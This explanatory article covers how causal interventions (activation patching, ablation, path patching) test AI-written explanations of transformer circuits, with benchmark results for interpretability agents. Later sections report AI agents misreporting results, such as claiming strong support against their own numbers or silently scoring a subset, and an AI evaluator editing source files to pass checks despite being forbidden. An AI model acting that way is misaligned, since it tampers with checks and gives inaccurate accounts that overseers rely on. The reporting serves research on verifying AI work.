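# Testing AI-written explanations of neural network circuits with causal interventions

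## What a circuit explanation claims and how an intervention can test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Developers choose the architecture and the training process, but training sets the weights, so someone has to work out afterwards how the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits that job into three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, then validate the descriptions.

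Describing the components has been slow work for human researchers, and AI systems can now do some of it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents sets of components and had them describe what each one does. A common proposal for checking whether such an explanation is true is a causal test. While the network runs, the tester changes its internal activity in a way that should (or should not) affect the output if the explanation is right, then observes what happens to the output.

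### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Together, these vectors are called the residual stream. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and later parts of the network read from it and add to it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) likens the residual stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

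Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to each position available to it, which in GPT-style models means the current position and those before it. The weights add up to one, and the head writes a weighted average of what it reads from those positions. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers are the components that most circuit explanations describe. A component's output on a particular input is called an activation.

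An attention layer with heads *h*₁ to *h*ₙ changes the residual stream from *x* to *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*ₙ(*x*). Because the heads' contributions are added together, an experimenter can replace one without changing the others in that layer.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model often studied in this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

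### Where a computation happens, and what it is

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The task of predicting it is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The paper's main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

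Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation (a subset of its components and the connections between them) that is responsible for some behaviour. A circuit in this sense is a claim about where the computation happens, but not about what any of the 26 heads does.

An explanation adds an account of what the circuit's heads do. Wang and colleagues propose that the network follows a short algorithm: find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign a group of heads to each step. Some heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has already appeared. Others act at the end of the prompt and use that signal to turn attention away from "John". The last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Two researchers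 could agree on the list of 26 heads but disagree about the algorithm and what each head does. Showing that those heads are enough to produce "Mary" would not settle their disagreement.

A test result on the GPT-2 small circuit is hard to check because nobody knows independently how the model picks the name. It helps to have a second, much smaller case where the mechanism is known because people built it in. Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their main example outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input (x, a, c, x), it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

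The program needs only one MLP layer and one attention head. The MLP layer, in the first of the model's two blocks, marks each position with 1 if the token is "x" and 0 if it is anything else. The head, in the second block, spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far and averages the marks. For the input (c, x, a):

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | x | a |
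| Mark from the MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head's weight on each position so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Compiled weights look nothing like the weights that training produces, so Khan and colleagues use a retrained version whose weights and activations resemble those of an ordinary network. Its MLP layer and head still perform the same functions as in the compiled model. The correct explanation of this model fits in two sentences, and anyone can compare a proposed explanation with it.

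### Patching and ablation

An intervention replaces an activation with a chosen value partway through a run and lets the rest of the network compute onward from there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write its effect as

effect = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)).

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the component, *z*₁ is the value *z* takes on that input without intervention, *z*₂ is the value the experimenter substitutes, and *m* is the number the experimenter chooses to measure from the output, such as the logit difference. The "do" marks an imposed value.

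The source of *z*₂ matters a lot. In activation patching, it comes from a run of the same network on another prompt. The experimenter starts with a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which matches it except that the right answer changes or disappears. For the prompt about John and Mary, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the corrupted version "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so no name is the right answer. Swapping John and Mary would have left a repeated name, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to use. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, records the output of one head, then runs the clean prompt with that recorded output in place of the head's own. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops, the head was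 carrying information that favoured "Mary".

The fraction model allows more specific predictions. Suppose the clean input is (c, x, a) and the corrupted input is (c, c, a). If the MLP layer only marks x's, then patching its output at position 2 from the corrupted run into the clean run should make the model output 0, 0, 0, even though the input still contains the "x". Swapping the layer's output for "c" with its output for "a" should change nothing, since both mean "not x". Khan and colleagues report measurements from one agent's run that are consistent with both predictions. Replacing the layer's output for "x" with its output for "c" had a nearly complete normalised effect of about 0.97. The layer's outputs for different non-x tokens were within 0.04 to 0.07 of one another, while its output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the rest.

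Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This can locate the components that make the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but not whatever makes the answer a city, because both runs share it.

Ablation instead aims to remove the information a component carries, to see what the network can do without it. In the fraction model, an experimenter might replace the head's output with its average over many inputs. The head's contribution then no longer depends on the tokens, and the model can't track the fraction. The experimenter could also replace the output with zeros or with the activation from an unrelated input. Miller and colleagues treat patching as one kind of ablation, since inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt also removes the information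 from the clean prompt.

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats attention heads and neurons as the intermediate variables. In its worked example, a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. When "nurse" is changed to "man", the figures become 31.5% and 2.4%. To find how much of this change passes through one head, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt and set the head to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". Experimenters can run a network on the same prompt under as many interventions as they like, whereas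 nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Mueller and colleagues write that researchers had been forcing individual neurons on and off since the late 2010s, but they credit Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces activation patching to both Vig and colleagues' work and a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The related term "interchange intervention" now often refers to a stricter test, in which the experimenter patches an activation and checks that the output changes to what the explanation's algorithm predicts. In the fraction model, the output would have to change to 0, 0, 0, whereas a looser test would accept any change.

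### Relying on the test instead of the explainer

Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and complain that researchers in the field have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. One way to check an AI-written explanation is to compare it with what human experts have published about the same circuit. Haklay and colleagues tried this and came to doubt the method. An AI system may have memorized the published answer, or may guess it from what the task looks like. The published answer may also be unreliable. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

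If a test rejects every wrong explanation, a reader can rely on it without trusting the person or AI system that wrote the explanation. Multiplication is such a test for factorisations, since anyone can check that 221 is 13 times 17, whoever made the claim. Interventions on a network are a weaker test because some wrong explanations can pass them.

A false pass is a wrong explanation that the test accepts. Khan and colleagues describe a planned test that would have produced one. The head in the fraction model attends evenly, but an agent wrote that it attends preferentially to the x's. A head that gave double weight to each "x" would output 1/2 at the third position of (c, x, a), where the right value is 1/3. For the same head, an agent planned to replace the output with its average and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. It would become less accurate under either description,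 because both make the head necessary, so the wrong description would pass. The test would show only that the head matters, which was already known when the agent received the circuit.

A false fail occurs when a test rejects a correct explanation. Suppose a tester removes the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, finds that the network still predicts "Mary", and concludes that those heads never copied the name. That conclusion would not follow, because Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over the copying when the name mover heads are removed.

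How much a reader can trust an explanation that passes a test depends on how often the test accepts wrong ones. Suppose half of 100 explanations are correct, and the test accepts all of those. If it also accepts one in ten of the wrong ones, 55 pass and about 91% of those are correct. If it accepts six in ten of the wrong ones, 80 pass and only 63% of those are correct. The explainer's reliability also matters. If only 10 of the 100 explanations are correct, 19 pass the better test, and 9 of those are wrong. A reader could ignore where an explanation came from only if the test's false-pass rate were close to zero.

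## How AI systems write circuit explanations and test their own claims

Khan and colleagues built HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that writes circuit explanations and tests them. An agent here is a language model inside a program that runs the code the model writes and returns the results to the model. HyVE receives a list of the circuit's components, so it does not search for the circuit itself. It also receives five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It has to work out from these what each component does and what the circuit as a whole computes.

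### The HyVE loop

HyVE takes the components one at a time and goes through the same steps for each:

1. The agent observes the component. It writes and runs code that records, for example, where a head attends or how an MLP layer's output differs between tokens. Interventions are off limits at this stage.
2. It proposes a hypothesis: what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it contributes to later components.
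3. It plans an intervention and writes down the result to expect if the hypothesis is right.
4. It writes code for the plan and runs it on the network. If the code crashes, the agent sees the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in all.
5. It gives a verdict of "support" or "refute". Its instructions are to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous.

If the verdict is "support", HyVE moves on to the next component. If it is "refute", HyVE returns to step 2 with the rejected hypothesis available for reference. Each component gets at most three rounds, which also means up to three chances for a wrong hypothesis to pass. If no hypothesis survives, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. After going through all the components, it gives each one a role tag from a fixed list of five and a one-sentence description, then describes the whole task.

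In HyVE, the same model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test and reads the result. Nobody sets a threshold in advance, so the model also decides how large an effect must be for the hypothesis to pass. The final entry for a component has only two fields, the tag and the description. A reader who sees only that entry can't tell a hypothesis that passed its test from one that was kept because HyVE ran out of rounds. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for human review.

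### Results on circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small circuits, including the fraction model, with 163 components in total. Each network was built to follow a program, and the correct explanation of its circuit can be read from that program. The five role tags are indicator (detects a property of one token), mapper (transforms the value at each position), combiner (merges two or more signals), aggregator (summarises several positions, for example as a count) and router (copies content from one position to another).

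Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each written description against the correct one, and the lower score counted. For a sample of 17 components, two people also rated each test plan from 0 to 2 on how well it would test the hypothesis.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
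| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores look better than they are because most components of each type share the same tag. Of the 120 MLP layers in the benchmark, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are aggregators. Tagging every MLP layer "mapper" and every head "aggregator" without running anything would get 104 of 163 right, or 64%, and Qwen's score was barely higher at 67%. The written descriptions are harder to guess, and the best model scored 0.59 on them.

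The agent could describe a circuit's task correctly while being wrong about every component, because it sees five input-output examples and is instructed to follow them wherever they conflict with the mechanism it has found. A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, suggests that something like this does happen. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same information for 31 of the circuits but did not prescribe any steps. It ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them, relied on observation alone for 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network for the other 4. Its task accuracy was still 0.767, the same as HyVE's on those circuits.

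HyVE's hypotheses mostly followed from its observations. On the 17-component sample, an annotator scored each of the three commercial models 1.94 out of 2 on this measure, and Qwen 1.41. The testing stage had more problems. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but about half of its code runs failed, often over details such as the shape of an array or the extra token at the start of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its plans tested less. The soundness ratings are rough, since the two raters' agreement on them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.83 for the quality of the descriptions.

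Khan and colleagues measured what testing added by removing the validation stage, so that the agent's first hypothesis went straight into the explanation. Task accuracy fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The quality of component descriptions fell by between 0.01 and 0.07. Part of this modest gain from validation may come from the agent's second and third attempts at a hypothesis, which were removed along with the stage. Most of the explanation's quality was already present in the first hypothesis. The main reason to test hypotheses is to give readers evidence for telling the good ones from the bad ones.

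### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark circuits average about two components each and carry out simple programs. For a harder case, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, that adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Five of the components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and some of these are backups for others. The other five are three later MLP layers and two later heads. Most of these five look important, but removing them makes little difference.

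The late MLP layers look important under the logit lens, a technique that converts an activation from the middle of the network into token scores as if it were the final output. For one of these layers, the correct sum was among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts. But when Khan and colleagues replaced that layer's output with zeros, accuracy only fell from 100% to 99%. The layer's output also gave high scores to the individual numbers A, B and C and to the sums of pairs, so the signal wasn't specific to the answer. The head that carries the first number put 98% of its attention on A at the end of the prompt. Zeroing this head's output there, by contrast, cut accuracy to 19%, and patching in its output from a prompt with a different A made the model give the sum for that other prompt 98% of the time.

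Khan and colleagues used interventions like these to work out reference roles for the ten components, and three people compared the agents' descriptions with those roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8 right and 2 partly right. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7 wrong, although it had the best task accuracy on the benchmark. It often treated attention patterns and logit-lens readings as proof that a component caused the answer, when they showed only that the component's activity correlated with the answer.

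The loop worked well on one head in this circuit. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, C, but ablating it caused no drop in accuracy, so Claude rejected this hypothesis. In the second round, it proposed that the head was a backup for the two main carriers and tested this by ablating all three together. Accuracy fell further than when only the two main carriers were ablated. In the reference measurements, accuracy was 41% with those two heads suppressed and 12% when the backup was zeroed as well. An agent that stopped after the first test could have concluded that the head did nothing. However, these results cover only ten components in one circuit, so they are weak evidence of how the models rank in general.

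### Published explanations as an answer key

Most circuits in trained models have no source program to check explanations against. To compare AI-written explanations with published ones, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and ran it on six circuits, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and others that compare years or complete acronyms. The agent had tools for attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, and its instructions required it to use patching. It averaged 4.5 rounds of experiments and 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then tried to match each of the agent's explanations to one of the human descriptions for the same circuit.

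The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results, and Claude wrote its explanation in one pass without designing any experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the comparison couldn't detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues stress the second possibility, since the score depends only on the final explanation, not on how the agent reached it. Some outside evidence supports the first possibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) have given interpretability agents no clear gains.

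A third possibility is that Claude already knew the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit, with no experiments or web access, it named the paper and listed the groups of heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. But Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the circuit. Its explanations weren't perfect copies of the paper's, and most avoided the paper's terminology. A researcher who read only the transcripts could easily have concluded that Claude had worked everything out from its experiments.

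Another circuit tracks which object is in which box. Claude said it did not know the published findings on that circuit, but it often guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on its evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 Claude receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives pure noise. On the indirect-object task, its accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7, then dropped clearly. Memory of the paper alone therefore can't account for its performance, because noise should then have made little difference. It is less clear why accuracy held steady up to 0.7. Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have detected the real pattern despite the noise, since the real results still make up 30% of its input at that point.

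Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the network's behaviour largely unchanged. An attention head has two sets of weights. The query and key weights decide where it attends (KQ), and the value and output weights decide what it writes (OV). The experimenters swap each set separately between two heads and measure how far the network's next-token probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two:

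dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (*d*_KQ + *d*_OV).

The agent's explanation groups the heads by function, and these distances show whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which is near 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to any other and negative if it is closer to another group. On the GPT-2 small indirect-object circuit, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 with a best run of 0.12, and the published groups scored 0.21. On the acronym circuit, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups. Groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones on four of the five circuits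 where Haklay and colleagues computed the measure, but there was almost no relationship on the Pythia-160M circuit.

An agent can't pass this measure from memory alone, because the distances come from the network itself. But the measure only tests which heads belong together. An agent could put the name mover heads in one group, describe all of them as attending to the previous token, and score the same as an agent that described them correctly. The measure might also penalise correct groups, since two heads in different layers could do the same job on information that the network encodes differently, and swapping them would then break both.

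### Turning prose into claims that can fail

Testing the description itself means working out what the network should do under an intervention if the description is true. A circuit explanation makes claims about location (which components matter), about role (what each one computes) and about how the parts combine (which component uses whose output). For the fraction model with the input (c, x, a), where the normal output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, those claims lead to predictions like these:

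| | Claim | Intervention | Output if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Only the MLP layer and the head matter | Replace the output of every other component with its output on a different input | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Role | The MLP layer marks whether a token is "x" | At position 1, insert the layer's output for an "x" | 1, 1, 2/3 |
| Combination | The marks affect the answer only through the head | Make the same change, but hold the head's output at its original value | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |

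The intervention in the second row also tests what the head does. If the head gave marked positions twice the weight of the others, the last number would be 4/5 instead of 2/3.

HyVE's own test of its hypothesis that the MLP layer detects "x" was similar to the test in the second row. The agent replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and also did the reverse, which had a normalised effect of about 0.99. The reverse patch adds a lot to the evidence because many kinds of damage could stop a network from counting an "x", but damage is unlikely to make it count a "c" as an "x". The hypothesis also included the claim that the layer's signal is the same at every position. Testing that claim requires a further patch, which inserts the layer's output for an "x" at one position into another position.

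In another benchmark task, the network labels words as spam or not spam. For the input (Hi, offer, free), it outputs "not spam, spam, spam". The MLP layer in this circuit checks each word against a list of spam keywords. An agent instead hypothesised that the layer detects spam patterns at particular positions by aggregating features from previous tokens. The agent planned to patch the layer at the spam positions, ablate one of its neurons and look for a drop in performance. As with the planned ablation of the fraction model's head, such a drop would also fit the correct description, and the plan did not test whether the layer used previous tokens.

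The agent could test that claim by changing the previous tokens and keeping the current one. For example, it could record the layer's output at "free" in (Hi, Hi, free) and insert it at "free" in (Hi, offer, free). If the layer only checks the current word, this should change nothing. If it aggregates earlier words, the two outputs should differ, and the swap should sometimes change the label over enough such pairs.

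Some descriptions are too vague to test. In a task that multiplies each number by the length of the sequence, an agent hypothesized that the MLP layer "applies a non-linear transformation to each token". That is true of practically every transformer MLP layer, so no experiment on this one could have counted against it. The correct description, that the layer computes the length of the sequence, predicts that patching in its output from a sequence of five numbers would make the network multiply by five.

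Haklay and colleagues print the agent's final explanation of one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9. The agent says the head finds the person who is not performing the current action and promotes that person's name, choosing the first one mentioned if there are several. Its causal evidence was that ablating the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, which shows that the head helps but not why. Under the published account, the network instead drops whichever name occurs twice. In the standard prompts, that is always the name of the person acting, so the two accounts predict the same thing.

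The agent's account and the published account make different predictions for a prompt such as "After John and Mary arrived, Peter thanked John and gave a drink to". Peter is acting, so under the agent's account the head should promote John, the first person mentioned who isn't acting. Under the published account, the head should not promote John, because his name occurs twice. The agent's explanation also leaves out how the head gets information about who is acting, so it makes no testable claim about how this head combines with the others.

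In each of these cases, the useful test is one where the explanation and its closest rival predict different outputs. HyVE's planning step requires the expected result if the hypothesis is right, but not what a rival would predict. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that starts from competing hypotheses and tests them with prompts designed for the purpose. However, the agent explains single features (patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable concept) rather than circuits, so it does not have to deal with claims about how components combine.

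### Checking whether the experiment supports the report

Even a well-designed test helps only if the agent runs it and reports the result accurately. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues examined 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate published papers, ten were the agent's answers to open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories from human researchers. An evaluator built on Claude Code used a checklist to check whether the conclusions followed from the results, whether the results were the same on a second run, and whether the findings held in new settings.

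In one replication, of the indirect-object circuit, the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its own code showed that the circuit had kept −4.2% of the full network's logit difference. A correct circuit should keep most of it, and a negative figure means that on average this one slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. In another project, on how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. In a third, the agent calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest.

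Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims and evidence were consistent. The human-written repositories had such failures too. Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The evaluator caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items, but versions that could only read the report, or could read the code without running it, agreed on about 45%. The agreement figures have weak support because the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one of them reviewed each project.

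In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files. They also say that a pass from the evaluator doesn't guarantee good research. The evaluator can catch a report that contradicts its own numbers, but it is much less likely to notice when an experiment that ran perfectly would have given the same result under a rival explanation.

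Some later systems build a separate check into the agent. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between several copies of Claude Opus 4.7. One copy designs and runs the experiments, another verifies them, and GPT-5.4 acts as an outside reviewer. One of its studies looked at how Pythia-1B, a small language model, separates facts from what someone believes. Zeroing one attention head cut the model's accuracy on what a person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, and hardly changed its ability to predict ordinary text. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on what the person believes rose to 1.00. These opposite effects rule out the possibility that the ablations simply damaged the network. They are good evidence about which heads each ability depends on, but weaker evidence about what those heads compute.

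*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than Khan and colleagues did, on a related task. Ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, searched a list of 131,072 features in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts that express the concept from texts that don't, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. The gap was much larger when Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen features to see whether the model would start producing the concept, with the best agent scoring 31.47 and the experts 57.75. The low score shows that a feature can track a concept closely and still have little influence on what the model writes. It doesn't show that the agents are bad at designing interventions, because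 they could measure when a feature was active but couldn't try amplifying it before they chose. Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their own measurements, which matters for any system where the AI that writes an explanation also judges whether it is correct.

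## Testing the circuit by patching and ablation

The location claim is a good first thing to test in a circuit explanation, because the test needs only the list of components. If those components can't produce the behaviour, there is little point in checking the description of each one. A tester can also run this test when an AI system has described the components too vaguely for any other test.

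### Four ways to test a list of components

Miller and colleagues write the intervention as

*F*(*x*) = *M*(*x* | do(*a* = *ã*)) for every activation *a* outside *C*.

Here *M* is the full network, *x* is the input and *C* is the circuit. Each *a* is an activation outside the circuit, and *ã* is its replacement. *F*(*x*) is the output after all the replacements. The network still computes the activations inside the circuit as usual, but from inputs that the replacements may have changed. If the circuit produces the behavior being tested, *F*(*x*) should be close to *M*(*x*). For the prompt about John and Mary, the tester could replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its output on the prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi. The network should still prefer "Mary" to "John".

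The tester can also start from the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations, and in either case can replace the circuit or everything outside it. This gives four tests:

| Test | Input | What the tester replaces | Source of the new values | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour disappears |
| Sufficiency | Clean | Everything else | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour remains |
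| Restoring the circuit | Corrupted | The circuit | Clean prompt | The behaviour appears |
| Restoring the rest | Corrupted | Everything else | Clean prompt | The behaviour stays absent |

Researchers often call the insertion of corrupted activations "noising" and the insertion of clean ones "denoising". These sound like mirror images, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that they can give opposite answers about the same component. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. Each has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour is present when the output is 1. In one network the output is A AND B, so it needs both. In another it is A OR B, so either will do. An explanation that lists only A is incomplete for both networks, and the four tests treat it like this:

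| Test of a circuit that lists only A | Output is A AND B | Output is A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: A = 0, B = 1 | 0, pass | 1, fail |
| Sufficiency: A = 1, B = 0 | 0, fail | 1, pass |
| Restoring the circuit: A = 1, B = 0 | 0, fail | 1, pass |
| Restoring the rest: A = 0, B = 1 | 0, pass | 1, fail |

The necessity test misses the omission in the AND network, and the sufficiency test misses it in the OR network. Running both tests would catch the omission in either network. Heimersheim and Nanda say that both structures can occur in real transformers. An AND can arise when one head depends on an earlier one, and an OR can arise when the network has backup heads.

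A search that patches one component at a time has the same problem. In the AND network, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so a search by noising finds both. A search by denoising finds neither, because denoising one alone doesn't restore the behaviour. These results are reversed in the OR network.

In this example, restoring the circuit gives the same result as the sufficiency test because neither A nor B feeds the other. The two tests can disagree when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If an experimenter records the neuron's value on "Nobel Peace" and inserts it into a run on random words, the network predicts "Prize". The recorded value already reflects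 the information the head copied, so a circuit that lists only the neuron passes the restoration test. The sufficiency test would reject that circuit because, with the head ablated, the neuron would no longer receive "Nobel" and couldn't produce the answer.

This matters when reading software output as well as papers. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), labels denoising a measure of sufficiency. A component that is sufficient in that sense can restore the behaviour when given a value computed by the whole network, but it may be unable to produce that value without the rest of the network.

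Restoring a component's clean value can also fail to recover the behaviour even when the component matters. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, the clean value may be incompatible with the rest of the corrupted run, or the behaviour may depend on something spread over several activations. The book recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and controls that patch unrelated states. These controls are especially important for AI-written explanations, because if patching an arbitrary set of heads changes the output as much as patching the circuit does, the result gives no reason to prefer the explainer's list.

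Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend using different prompts to search for a circuit and to confirm it. During the search, narrow changes to a prompt help an experimenter work out what one component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, the tester should vary everything in the prompts that the circuit is supposed to use, and corrupt every component outside the circuit at once. Otherwise, the test may miss a component that the explainer left out.

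### Nodes, edges and paths

The tests described so far replace a component's whole output, which researchers call a node intervention. Every later component that uses the output then receives the changed value. Finding out which of those later components matter requires a narrower intervention.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the difference with a network of two components, *f*₀ and *f*₁:

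output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The output of *f*₀ goes to *f*₁ and also straight to the final output. To put numbers on this, let *f*₀ double its input and *f*₁ square its input, with *x* = 1 as the clean input and *x* = 0 as the corrupted one. On the clean input, *f*₀ produces 2 and *f*₁ receives 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On the corrupted input, *f*₀ produces 0. Inserting that 0 into the clean run has three different effects, depending on where it goes:

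| Where the tester inserts the corrupted value of *f*₀ | Output |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 |
| Everywhere (node) | 2 |
| Only where *f*₁ reads it (edge) | 4 |
| Only where the final output reads it (edge) | 10 |

The node intervention shows that *f*₀ matters, and the edge interventions show that it matters mostly through *f*₁. An edge is a connection from one component to one particular place where its output is used.

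Edge interventions leave the later part of the route uncontrolled. Suppose a third component, *f*₂, also reads *f*₁. Changing what *f*₁ receives from *f*₀ changes the output of *f*₁, and that change reaches both *f*₂ and the final output. A path intervention follows one complete route, such as *f*₀ to *f*₁ to the final output, while *f*₂ still receives the original value of *f*₁. To do this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy each component so that every reader has its own copy. The example with two components then becomes

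output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀,

with a separate copy of the input for each of the four paths. The tester feeds the clean input to the paths that the explanation calls important and a different input to all the others.

The number of paths limits how often researchers can use path-based evaluation. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, and about 11,600 edges if each pair of connected components counts once, but it has roughly 10¹⁷ paths, even without counting token positions separately. Miller and colleagues say path-based evaluation is often intractable and leave it out of their experiments.

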